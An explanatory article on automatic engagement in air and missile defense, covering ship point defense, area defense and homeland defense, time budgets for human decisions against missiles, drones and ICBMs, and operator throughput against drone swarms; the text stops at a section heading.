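# Automatic engagement beyond point defense: from ship and base protection to area and homeland defense

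## What is automatic engagement, and why was it accepted for point defense?

Automatic engagement is a mode in which a weapon system, once a person has switched it on, selects targets and fires without a person approving each shot. It is used mainly for air defense against aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defense system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The principle has hardly changed since then. A radar finds and tracks the threat, and a computer controls the fire.

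SIPRI's researchers found automatic or semi-automatic air defense systems in at least 89 countries. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted only defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision, and found that at least 30 countries had or were developing them.

Armed forces accepted automatic engagement for the limited task of defending a ship or a base. When fast missiles approach, the crew may have too little time to approve each shot, so the weapon may fire on its own. Drone swarms, hypersonic weapons and lasers now create pressure for the same automation over much larger areas. Golden Dome, a US program begun in 2025 to defend the whole country against attack from the air and from space, adds to that pressure.

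Experts disagree about whether the older systems count as autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It fires when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description such as a radar signature, a speed and a direction. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) classifies ship guns that shoot down missiles as autonomous weapons under this definition. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz thought that a definition that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, because the public was worried about future machines.

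Whether the old guns count as autonomous weapons matters because, if they do, their record becomes a precedent for new ones. People do cite it that way. For example, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems as evidence that autonomy in weapons is decades old. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. The directive does require a senior review for some autonomous weapons, but its local-defense exception exempts certain supervised defensive systems.

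### One engagement, step by step

An engagement has six steps: detect, track, classify, decide, fire, and assess. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for the manuals of ship combat systems, lists a similar sequence of detection, tracking and identification, evaluating the threat and pairing a weapon with it, engagement, and assessing the result.

The Phalanx is the simplest case. It is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, and it serves as a ship's last line of defense. The radar sends out radio signals and receives the echoes (detect). From successive echoes the computer works out where the object is heading and how fast (track). Classification then comes down to three tests, which SIPRI sets out:

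1. Is the object getting closer?
2. If it keeps to its predicted path, will it hit the ship?
3. Does its speed fall between a lower and an upper limit?

The gun engages only objects that pass all the tests. An airliner that will cross ten kilometers off the bow passes the first test for half of its flight past the ship, because it is getting closer. It fails the second because its path does not run through the ship. A missile on its final run passes both, and it is fast enough to pass the speed test as well.

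None of this identifies the object, because the Phalanx only checks whether it moves as an attack would. Larger systems add identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that a friendly aircraft answers with a coded reply. SIPRI notes that IFF is uncommon on close-in guns like the Phalanx, and that it can confirm a friend but not an enemy, since an aircraft that doesn't reply may be civilian or have a broken transponder.

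The next step is to decide which object to shoot first and whether to shoot at all. A close-in gun generally shoots at the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, Israel's defense against rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and may recommend not intercepting it if nothing of value is there, which saves interceptors. After the shot, the radar shows whether the object is still coming. If it is, the sequence returns to the decision step.

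Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, does the same work with more sensors, more weapons and many more kinds of target. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a Navy account, describes how it works. A large radar detects the threat, and the Command and Decision computing element merges reports from several sensors into one track file. Operators choose the weapon, and the Weapon Control System calculates the timing, intercept point and firing parameters. Fire-control radars then help guide the missile. In this ordinary sequence, choosing the weapon is the only step done by a person, and the whole sequence takes seconds.

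### Who takes which step

Three terms describe how much control a person has over an engagement. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human *on* the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can monitor the engagement and halt it. Scharre and Horowitz stress that these terms describe the relation between person and machine, not the machine's intelligence. A land mine, for example, is a simple device, but it operates with a human out of the loop.

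| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | No human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Machine proposes, person can correct | Machine, by preset rules | Machine, by preset rules |
| Decide | Machine recommends, person approves | Machine, person can veto | Machine |
| Fire | Machine, after approval | Machine, person can halt | Machine |
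| Assess | Person judges whether to fire again | Machine, person watches | Machine |

Much of the table is the same in every column because machines detect and track targets in every mode, and a person who approves a shot usually does so from a computed track on a screen. The modes differ in how the decision to fire is made, and the technical difference can be small. For example, a Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors and weapons. After the same computation, the system either shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself.

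Almost no real air defense systems fit the last column. SIPRI found in 2017 that designers intend all air defense systems to work under human supervision. The clearest example of a weapon that no human controls after launch is the Israeli Harpy, an attack weapon that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on enemy radars. It was the only operational weapon of its type that Scharre and Horowitz could find in 2015.

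### What the crew sets beforehand and what it can stop

With a human on the loop, most of the human judgment comes before the attack. On the Phalanx, the crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. On larger ships, the crew enters "doctrine," the Navy's term here for standing instructions to the computer. According to the *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* specification, the crew enters it manually to adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats and to the tactical situation. SIPRI reports that operators also enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

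Whitely, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a hypothetical air attack on a group of ships with the Ship Self-Defense System. The tactical action officers, who run the fight from each ship's combat center, have entered the self-defense doctrine earlier in the evening. When a track changes from unknown to hostile, the system alerts them. They evaluate the targets, engage in semi-automatic mode, and switch to full automatic only for the last kills. People are meant to approve engagements while there is time, with the system applying the rules they entered earlier when there isn't.

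Aegis can attack as well as defend, but SIPRI reports that crews reserve its full automatic mode for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI's source is a 2005 conference paper on simulations of naval air defense, which is better evidence of how the Navy thought about the mode then than of current settings. Still, the report is consistent with other accounts. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), written by a Navy commander at the Naval War College, describes operation with a person in the loop as standard peacetime procedure. Crews can set Aegis to require an operator's permission before it engages, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch disables the missile launchers.

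Montgomery thinks this caution carries a risk. In the fictional scene that opens the paper, a destroyer in the South China Sea is running with these settings when supersonic missiles appear. The crew has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds, and the ship is lost. An invented scene can't show how often this would happen, but it illustrates the purpose of automatic mode, which is to respond when the crew doesn't have time to.

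The commander decides whether to activate the system, watches it while it runs and can shut it off. Once an engagement begins, the crew's main power is to stop the engagement. But Scharre and Horowitz concede that it may be over before anyone can prevent a wrong shot, and that the operator can reliably do no more than stop the system from operating further. Supervision of this kind limits a mistake to one shot or a few.

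### Point, area and homeland defense

*Point defense* means protecting one ship, base or other small site from incoming weapons. The Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are the usual examples, and guns of this class have a range of a kilometer or two.

*Area defense* protects a region, such as a city or a battle zone, with weapons that reach well beyond their own position. SIPRI puts Iron Dome in this class because it can cover a border or a city. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, is also an area defense system. Its crews choose the mode according to the threat and the circumstances. *Meaning-less Human Control* is among the studies that discuss its friendly-fire accidents of 2003. The long-range Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, at distances of up to 250 kilometers.

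Area grows with the square of reach, so the areas covered differ far more than these distances do. A circle with a radius of two kilometers covers less than 13 square kilometers, while one with a radius of 250 kilometers covers about 196,000, nearly the size of Great Britain.

*Homeland defense* is the protection of a whole country's territory, here against missiles, aircraft and drones. The contiguous United States is some 4,500 kilometers wide, so no single weapon can cover it and the defense has to be a network. The first such network, SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), already used a good deal of automation when it began directing the continent's air defense in the late 1950s. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the US military's interest in this automation to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic attack by bombers. SAGE's computers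 took in reports from radars around the edge of the country, generated tracks and showed operators which defenses were in range. The operators then ordered the engagement. The first steps of the sequence were therefore automated at national scale decades ago, and the current discussion is about automating the order to fire.

One ship can do both point and area defense, but the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, treats them as separate missions for Aegis destroyers. It runs flight tests for area air defense, while self-defense has a separate requirement, the Probability of Raid Annihilation, which is the chance of destroying a whole incoming raid. If SIPRI's account of full automatic mode is right, full automation is accepted for self-defense but not for area defense, even though both missions use the same combat system, with the same radar and computers.

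### Six conditions

Militaries wanted automatic engagement because they had too little time to respond to some attacks. Scharre and Horowitz describe the supervised systems as answers to attacks so fast that a person could not physically approve each shot and still defend the ship. The practice was acceptable, not just needed, because six features of point defense made the risk tolerable. No single author lists all six. Some appear in the literature as conditions of use, and the rest follow from how the weapons work.

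The defended volume is small. SIPRI describes close-in weapons as built for a limited zone, such as the area around a ship or base, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to a UN meeting in Geneva, lists "restricted areas" among the constraints on present use. A commander can know most of what is inside a few kilometers of sea or sky, clear the area, and notice when something new enters.

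Scharre and Horowitz state that the supervised systems target objects (missiles, rockets and aircraft) and never people, and the ICRC reports the same practice. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) observes that, apart from land mines, autonomous targeting was first used against objects at sea and in the air, where the surroundings are generally less complex.

Some evidence suggests that this condition guided choices. The South Korean company DODAAM designed a sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, to detect, warn and shoot human intruders without an operator. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, and the company says every user has since set the gun to require human approval. The gun resembles a smaller-caliber version of a ship's close-in gun, but buyers did not trust it as much when the targets were people. The condition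 still has a weakness, because an aircraft is an object with people in it.

In point defense, an object's flight path and speed are strong evidence of whether it is hostile. None of these authors states this as a condition, so the basis here is SIPRI's technical description. Air defense systems generally identify threats by trajectory and velocity, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The system therefore doesn't have to judge intent, which machines do badly. SIPRI's researchers found no deployed system in 2017 that could recognize suspicious human behavior on a battlefield.

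Militaries activate these weapons for short periods. The main evidence is a 2021 statement by the ICRC that militaries mostly use them "for limited periods of time". The ICRC gave no figures, and practice surely varies between a ship in port and a ship under fire. Short periods make sense because crews choose their settings for a situation they can see, and the longer the system runs, the more likely it is that the situation has changed.

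Scharre and Horowitz stress the operators' physical access as well as their supervision. The operators are on the ship or base they defend, so they can override the hardware if the software fails or an enemy has hacked it. In the U.S. Army interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre answers people who say that Aegis already settles the case for autonomous weapons. He says the true parallel would be to switch Aegis to a setting he calls "full auto-special", turn the ship toward enemy land and have everybody get off.

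A crew on the scene can still make bad judgments, however. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Aegis data correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the officers, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was a descending combat aircraft. People made the decision to fire, and the error was theirs. SIPRI concludes that human supervision can itself cause failures when training is poor or the display is too complex for the situation. The case weakens both the claim that a crew makes automatic engagement safe and the claim that requiring human approval of each shot would be safer.

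A wrong shot in point defense does limited harm. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. At sea, civilians are often absent anyway. According to SIPRI, the land version of the Phalanx engages only projectiles in the air, while the ship version can also fire at fast attack boats. This seems to be because collateral damage and mistaken targets are more likely on land.

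Active protection systems on armored vehicles are a second example. They detect an incoming anti-tank missile and fire at it within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to supervise the shot. Many designs use explosive rounds that could kill civilians or friendly troops nearby, even though the system defends a tiny volume and targets an object. Partly for this reason, the United States, which pioneered the technology, had still not formally fielded a system by 2017.

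The ICRC says that these limits do not address every humanitarian and legal concern, and that such weapons are less reliable in war than peacetime use suggests, because enemies hack, deceive and jam them. But it treats the limits as proof that militaries already restrain themselves.

The conditions also depend on one another. The second Phalanx test, whether the object will hit the defended point, works because the system defends a single point, such as a ship. If it defended a city instead, many more flight paths would end inside the defended area, including those of airliners approaching the city's airport. Iron Dome partly avoids this problem by predicting where a rocket will land, which works well for rockets that follow a predictable arc but less well for anything that can turn. Longer range also means longer watches and a crew that may be hundreds of kilometers from where the debris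 falls.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, treats mission duration and geographic extent as a separate risk category because either can invalidate an assessment made before the mission. The same year, the ICRC warned of military interest in a wider range of targets, larger areas, longer periods and less supervision, which would affect at least four of the six conditions. Anyone arguing for automatic engagement over a region or a country therefore has to show which of the six still hold when the defended area and the list of threats grow.

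## How much time is left for a human decision?

Armed forces accepted automatic engagement on ships because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile. Whether the same reason applies to a city or a whole country depends on how much time a person would have there. A simple time budget gives an estimate:

*decision time = time from first detection to the last useful intercept − time to form a track − interceptor flight time*

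First detection is when a sensor picks up the threat. The last useful intercept is the latest moment at which a hit still protects the target. A missile that breaks up 200 meters from a ship can still hit the ship with burning fragments, so the intercept has to happen farther away. The time to form a track is how long the computer needs to calculate the threat's course and speed accurately enough to aim at it, a result engineers call a firing solution. Flight time is how long the interceptor takes to reach the threat.

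If the time left for a human decision is zero, the system has to fire as soon as it has a firing solution, without waiting for anyone to approve the shot. If the time left is negative, the interceptor arrives too late even if the system fires automatically.

A person doesn't get all of the decision time. The decision time in *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004) also includes communication between the parts of the system, estimating what the attacking missile can do, and resolving doubts about the defense's own performance. A fully automatic system needs some of this time too.

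The five cases below apply the budget. The inputs for ships, drones and glide vehicles are illustrative round numbers, and real values would depend on the weapons, sensors and weather. Most inputs for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) come from published physics studies.

### Sea-skimming missiles and slow drones

A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar for most of its flight. The radar can first detect it at a distance of about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. With the radar at 20 meters and the missile at 5, the distance is 27.6 kilometers. This example assumes that the last useful intercept is 2 kilometers from the ship, the computer needs 5 seconds to form a track, and the interceptor needs 3 seconds to reach the intercept point.

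A subsonic missile at 280 meters per second reaches the 2-kilometer point 91 seconds after detection, which leaves 83 seconds for a decision. A supersonic missile at 850 meters per second gets there in 30 seconds, which leaves 22 for a decision.

The crew has those 22 seconds only if it fires a single shot at the last possible moment. If it wants time to fire again after a miss, the first intercept has to happen almost 9 kilometers out, allowing 5 seconds to check the result. Decision time then falls to between four and five seconds, close to what the crew had in Montgomery's fictional scene. If clutter from the waves hides the missile until it is 10 kilometers away, even a single last-moment shot leaves little more than one second to decide.

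A one-way attack drone is a small aircraft that carries explosives and crashes into its target. At 50 meters per second (180 kilometers per hour), it is far slower than a missile. If a radar detects it 20 kilometers from a base, it needs six minutes to come within 2 kilometers. Allowing 15 seconds for the track, because a small, slow object is easy to confuse with a bird, and 3 seconds for the interceptor leaves about 5 minutes and 40 seconds for a decision. If the radar detects the drone at only 5 kilometers, 42 seconds remain. A person has time to decide about a single drone in both cases, but the number of targets would strain the operators if a hundred drones came at once.

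### Hypersonic glide vehicles

Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound. An ICBM warhead is also hypersonic, and it is usually faster than a glide vehicle. The glide vehicle is harder to stop because, after a rocket launches it, it glides through the upper atmosphere and can turn, while a ballistic warhead coasts through space on a predictable arc.

Flying lower also delays detection from the ground. A radar at sea level can detect an object at an altitude of 40 kilometers only when it is within about 700 kilometers. A powerful enough radar could detect a warhead at an altitude of 400 kilometers from more than 2,000 kilometers away.

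Suppose the vehicle glides at 3 kilometers per second and the defense has to hit it at least 50 kilometers from the target. The vehicle covers the 650 kilometers between detection and that point in 217 seconds. Forming a track takes 20 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 33, which leaves 164 seconds, or just under three minutes, for a human decision.

If satellites detect the launch after one minute and follow the vehicle over a 3,000-kilometer flight, about 920 seconds pass between detection and the last useful intercept. Allowing a full minute to establish the track leaves about 14 minutes for a decision.

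This gain depends on satellites that can follow the glider after its rocket burns out. Early-warning satellites detect the bright exhaust of a rocket engine, and a glider is much dimmer. It can also turn at any time, so a commander with 14 minutes of warning may know that an attack is under way without knowing which city it will reach. The commander can decide whether to defend but has to wait to aim. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) covers North Korean ICBMs but not glide vehicles, which it expects to be much harder to defend against.

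### An ICBM in midcourse

An ICBM flies in three phases. In the boost phase its engines burn. In midcourse the warhead coasts through space, along with spent rocket parts and any decoys. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. For a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, the 2025 study gives three to five minutes for boost, 20 to 30 minutes for midcourse and less than a minute for the terminal phase.

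The current US defense against such missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Satellites and forward radars report a launch within a minute. Suppose the tracking radars need two minutes after the missile's engines stop to form a good track, and the interceptor flies for ten minutes. If the missile's flight phases are the shortest the American Physical Society gives, the last useful intercept comes 23 minutes after launch, which leaves eight minutes for a decision. If they are the longest, 18 minutes are left.

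The difficulty in midcourse is deciding what to shoot at. In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a decoy balloon travels alongside the warhead and can look much like it. According to the 2025 study, the defense would fire four or five interceptors at each object it couldn't identify, so 44 interceptors would be enough for only 8 to 11 objects. The commander has time to decide how to use them but may lack the information to use them well.

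A computer also makes the final choice of target, even if a human approved the launch. The interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into its target. Its sensors can detect the warhead and nearby objects only in about the last minute, and can't make out their shapes until a few seconds before impact. The onboard computer then chooses which object to hit, as it must when the interceptor is thousands of kilometers away.

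### An ICBM in the boost phase

Hitting the missile before it releases decoys would avoid the identification problem. The 2025 executive order behind Golden Dome, quoted in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), calls for space-based interceptors "capable of boost-phase intercept", which are weapons in orbit that would fly down or across to a rising missile. Stein, Lewis and Lair think they would be expensive and easy to circumvent.

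The American Physical Society has studied the timing twice. For the first study, published in 2003, physicists and engineers built computer models of missiles, sensors and interceptors and simulated their encounters. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, who worked on the study, describe its assumptions as generally optimistic in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2004). The group assumed that the attacker had missile technology from the early 1960s and that the defense could use anything ready to deploy within ten years. They left out command and control, reliability and countermeasures.

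Solid-propellant missiles burn out faster than liquid-propellant ones. The first study modeled solid-propellant ICBMs that burned for 170 seconds and a liquid-propellant one that burned for 240 seconds. The 2025 study modeled North Korea's solid-propellant Hwasong-18 and liquid-propellant Hwasong-15. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) assumed a solid-propellant missile that burned for 180 seconds.

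| Study and missile | Earliest firing solution after launch | Last useful intercept after launch | Left for decision and interceptor flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, solid | 45 s | 165 s | 120 s |
| 2003, liquid | 65 s | 235 s | 170 s |
| 2025, Hwasong-18 (solid) | 45 s | 145 s | 100 s |
| 2025, Hwasong-15 (liquid) | 65 s | 260 s | 195 s |
| Wright, solid | 45 s | 175 s | 130 s |

The defense loses the first 45 seconds after launch, mostly because of clouds. Satellites can't reliably detect a missile beneath thick cloud, so the studies assume first detection at an altitude of about 7 kilometers. A solid-propellant missile takes about 30 seconds to climb that high, and the defense then needs another 15 seconds to estimate its path.

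The last useful intercept has to come before burnout because the final seconds of thrust add so much range. Wright calculates that a missile with a 10,000-kilometer range could still fly about 8,000 kilometers if its thrust were stopped four seconds early, enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. To keep the warhead from reaching Alaska, the defense would have to stop the thrust about 12 seconds early. The 2025 study sets an earlier deadline than the others for the solid-propellant missile, which would have to be hit within 145 seconds of launch to keep the warhead from reaching Boston. Protecting Alaska as well would require an even earlier hit.

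The time left for a decision depends on how far the nearest interceptor is from the intercept point. The 2025 study's model interceptor accelerates at 10 g to a speed of 4 kilometers per second. Ignoring gravity and height differences, its flight time in seconds is roughly the distance in kilometers divided by four, plus 20. An interceptor 300 kilometers from the intercept point needs about 95 seconds, which leaves 5 of the 100 seconds available against the Hwasong-18. From 200 kilometers, it needs 70 seconds, which leaves 30. Against the Hwasong-15, an interceptor 300 kilometers away would leave 100 seconds for a decision.

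A government can therefore gain decision time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. The 2025 study estimated how many that would take, assuming that the system would not defend Alaska or the northern parts of the coasts and the Midwest.

| Missiles launched almost together | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-propellant | 400 | 500 |
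| 4 liquid-propellant | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-propellant | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-propellant | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-propellant | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed rises so steeply in the solid-propellant rows because the area an interceptor can cover depends on the square of its reach. The model interceptor can travel about 400 kilometers in 120 seconds, but only about 280 in 90 seconds. This cuts the area it can cover by about half, so the defense needs about twice as many interceptors.

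The other way to gain decision time is to build faster interceptors, which have to carry more fuel. Wright calculated that in a constellation of 2,000 evenly spaced satellites, each would have a mass of 855 kilograms with no decision time and 2,490 kilograms with 30 seconds. Across the constellation, those 30 seconds would add about 3,300 metric tons, or some 110 tons for every second. If the satellites were instead placed in widely spaced groups of five, as in a 2025 proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, he found that each would need a mass of almost 20 tons even with no decision time, and that the interceptor could not arrive in time if 30 seconds were allowed for a decision.

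### Why a larger area often gives more time

| Threat and first detection | Detection to last useful intercept | Track | Interceptor flight | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimmer, ship's radar | 91 s | 5 s | 3 s | 83 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer, ship's radar | 30 s | 5 s | 3 s | 22 s |
| One-way drone, radar at 20 km | 360 s | 15 s | 3 s | 5.7 min |
| Glide vehicle, ground radar | 217 s | 20 s | 33 s | 2.7 min |
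| Glide vehicle, satellites | 923 s | 60 s | 33 s | 14 min |
| ICBM in midcourse | 22–34 min | 4–6 min | 10 min | 8–18 min |
| Solid-propellant ICBM in boost, interceptor 200–300 km away | 115 s | 15 s | 70–95 s | 5–30 s |

Defenders of regions and countries have the most time to decide. An ICBM flies at about eight times the speed of the supersonic sea-skimmer, but satellites detect its launch and it then has to travel 10,000 kilometers, while the sea-skimmer first appears 28 kilometers away.

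However, a larger defended area doesn't create this time by itself. If the same ship has to protect another one 15 kilometers away in the direction of the attack, it must hit the supersonic missile 17 kilometers from its own deck. The missile travels from the radar horizon to that point in about 12 seconds, but the interceptor needs 24 seconds to get there. That leaves no time for a human decision, and even automatic fire would be too late.

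An airborne radar at an altitude of 3 kilometers could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometers. If the ship could fire on that radar's data, its crew would have almost four minutes for a decision when protecting the other ship, and nearly four and a half when protecting only their own. Detecting the threat farther out gives defenders more time, and larger defenses usually have the sensors to do that. The drone over a city is not always an easy case, because the time available depends on where it is detected. With radars 200 kilometers ahead of the city, the defenders have about an hour. If the drone flies between hills and first appears over the suburbs, they have less time than the crew of a ship facing a subsonic missile.

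The boost phase is different because the deadline comes at the start of the flight. If the defense has to stop a missile within the first two and a half minutes, the long distance from North Korea to Boston gives it no extra time.

### Does homeland defense leave no time for people?

Supporters of full automation can make a serious case from these numbers. They can argue that the extra minutes in midcourse may be worth little, because nobody has shown a reliable way to tell warheads from good decoys, so the defense should hit missiles while they are still under power. Against a modern solid-propellant missile, that means firing within seconds, and a single warhead that gets through could kill a million people. On this view, having more time in the later phases doesn't justify requiring a human decision in the one phase where the defense has a real chance.

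In 2003 the American Physical Society found that in most situations the decision to fire would have to be "almost automatic". In its 2025 study, the society reached the same conclusion about firing at the earliest moment.

But the argument also assumes that a boost-phase defense would work if it didn't have to wait for human approval, and the evidence for that is weaker. The 2025 study looked at interceptors with a speed of 5 kilometers per second on ships or drones near North Korea. Even with no decision time, they could not reach a Hwasong-18 launched toward Boston from the north-central part of the country. They could reach one launched toward Los Angeles, but only from a very small area, and only if North Korea's air and sea defenses extended no more than 100 kilometers offshore. Adding 30 seconds of decision time eliminated that area. The Los Angeles case is a real but narrow example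 of human approval removing the defense's only chance to intercept.

Designers could also build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute, according to Defense Department studies cited by Wright. Because 45 seconds would pass before the first firing solution, no rocket interceptor could reach such a missile before it burned out. In *SDI* (1988), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment expected faster-burning missiles to push the defense toward beam weapons.

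The conclusion is almost the reverse for liquid-propellant missiles, where thirty seconds of decision time would add 100 interceptors to a constellation of 400. That would be expensive, but a government that can afford the first 400 can choose to buy 100 more.

Whether any of these systems would be worth building is disputed. Inside Defense's *DOD Should Not Invest In Boost-Phase Missile Defense* reports that the National Academy of Sciences found boost-phase defense neither practical nor cost-effective for the foreseeable future. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the pessimism of the American Physical Society's newer study when the study's first edition came out.

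Firing as early as possible isn't always best, even for an automatic system. Wright notes that a solid-propellant missile travels less than 10 kilometers in height and range between 30 and 45 seconds after launch. The defense knows little about what the missile is or where it is going. Only a few interceptors are within reach at any moment, and a wrong guess wastes one. An interceptor launched too early also needs more fuel to correct its course.

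By 75 seconds the missile has traveled about 70 kilometers. Its first stage has burned out, which confirms the type of propellant and makes the rest of its path easier to predict. So the extra 30 seconds would improve an automatic decision as well as a human one. The defense should wait that long anyway, so a person who could approve the shot within that period would add little delay. These timings don't show whether someone can make a useful judgment in half a minute from a computer-generated track.

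Homeland defense leaves time for a human decision when the intercept happens in midcourse. The warhead's terminal phase lasts less than a minute, but by then the sensors should have tracked it for 20 minutes or more, and a commander can authorize the shot before re-entry begins. There is also time against glide vehicles if satellites can follow them, and against drones and cruise missiles if the sensors are far enough forward.

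It holds for solid-propellant missiles in boost, unless the defense pays for many more or much heavier interceptors. It can also hold wherever the defense detects an attack late. A short-range missile launched from a ship near the coast could strike the homeland with much less warning than an ICBM gives. The American Physical Society lists such missiles among the ways around current defenses. Kleppner and colleagues thought defending against them was feasible only if Navy ships stayed within about 40 kilometers of the launching vessel.

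### What earlier warning can buy back

Better satellites have already increased the time available for boost-phase defense. The older US warning satellites, the Defense Support Program, could not detect a rocket's exhaust until the rocket was 10 kilometers up, and they scanned each spot only once every 10 seconds. Kleppner and colleagues describe a modern system that would scan once a second and detect the rocket at about 7 kilometers, where thick cloud usually ends. The American Physical Society estimated in 2003 that the old satellites needed 30 seconds longer to produce a firing solution, which is as much time as the studies allow for a decision.

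The studies' 45-second figure already includes this improvement, so it can't be counted again. Even a perfect tracker could save only the 15 seconds between detection and the firing solution. On a clear day a satellite might detect the launch sooner, but a bright spot on the ground may be a fire, and a rocket's destination is hard to predict while it is still climbing almost straight up. According to the 2025 study, distributed sensors and machine learning might speed up the estimate, but nobody has yet quantified the gain.

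Early warning can add much more time against other threats. In the glide-vehicle example, satellites added 11 minutes. For the single ship facing a supersonic missile, an airborne radar added four minutes to the 22 seconds the crew would otherwise have had. In both cases, the money goes to sensors and communication links, and a person still makes the decision. But an enemy can attack or jam those sensors and links. If the ship loses the airborne radar, the crew has only 22 seconds again, so it may still need an automatic mode in reserve.

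### What deciding in advance can replace

When there is no time to decide after a launch, people can still make some decisions beforehand. A government could allow automatic fire only during a declared state of alert, only against rockets launched from a defined area, and only for a set number of hours. A ship's crew does something similar when it enters standing instructions before an attack. People then have hours to weigh the political situation and the risk of error, and the computer checks within seconds whether a launch meets the conditions.

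The defense would need some such system of advance decisions in any case. In its first minutes of flight, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like an ICBM, and the world launches more than 200 space rockets a year. Barton and colleagues concluded that the defense would often have to shoot at every rocket not cleared before launch. A list of announced space launches would therefore help protect peaceful rockets, but a late or missing entry could lead to an attack on one.

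A launch area is easier to define for North Korea than for a large country with mobile missiles. The interceptors' instructions would have to specify this area, because a satellite 300 kilometers up circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and passes over many countries. If an operator could switch a satellite to automatic with no limit on location, it would be permitted to fire over every country on its path.

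Knowing the launch area also isn't enough to predict where the damage will fall. A boost-phase hit stops the missile but may leave the warhead intact, which would then continue on a shorter path. A warhead launched from North Korea could land in China, Russia, Canada or parts of the United States, according to the 2025 study. The American Physical Society found in 2003 that the defense might have to hit within a window of 5 to 10 seconds to keep the warhead off friendly territory, and doubted that it could time the hit so precisely. A president can accept that risk in advance but can't know then which town will be under the path.

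Advance permission doesn't settle factual questions about a particular launch either. A person or a machine still has to judge whether the signal is real, whether the rocket is an ICBM, and whether the situation has changed since the permission began. A test launch while the permission was in force would meet all its conditions.

If the permission applies only in a crisis, the boost-phase defense can't respond to a surprise attack at any other time, because approval can't come fast enough. Year-round permission protects against surprise, but granting it is no longer a decision about a particular situation. It would also remove a limit that made automatic fire tolerable on ships, where it was activated only for short periods.

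## Can human operators keep up with drone swarms?

A base's crew has about five minutes to decide what to do about one slow drone. If a hundred appear together, the crew has to make a hundred decisions in the same five minutes. It can therefore fall behind even when each drone, on its own, is slow enough to leave time for a decision.

Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. In the mass raids of recent years, large numbers of drones simply flew preset routes. Those raids are still the best evidence of how many drones an attack can involve, although a true swarm could time its arrival more tightly.

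A simple throughput model estimates how many targets a crew can handle:

*decisions possible = operators × length of the window ÷ seconds per decision*

The time operators have to decide is what remains after subtracting the time needed for tracking and for the interceptor's flight. If that leaves 300 seconds and each decision takes 10 seconds, two operators can make 60 decisions. If 100 drones attack, the operators will not have time to decide on 40 of them.

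The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 seconds per decision. At 5 seconds, the same crew could deal with all 100 drones, but at 20 seconds, only 30.

The model also gives an upper limit, because it assumes that all the drones are on the screen from the start, that no two operators pick the same drone, and that every shot hits. If each shot instead has a 70 percent chance of hitting and the crew approves another shot after every miss, 100 drones take about 143 decisions on average.

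### Four ways to raise the limit

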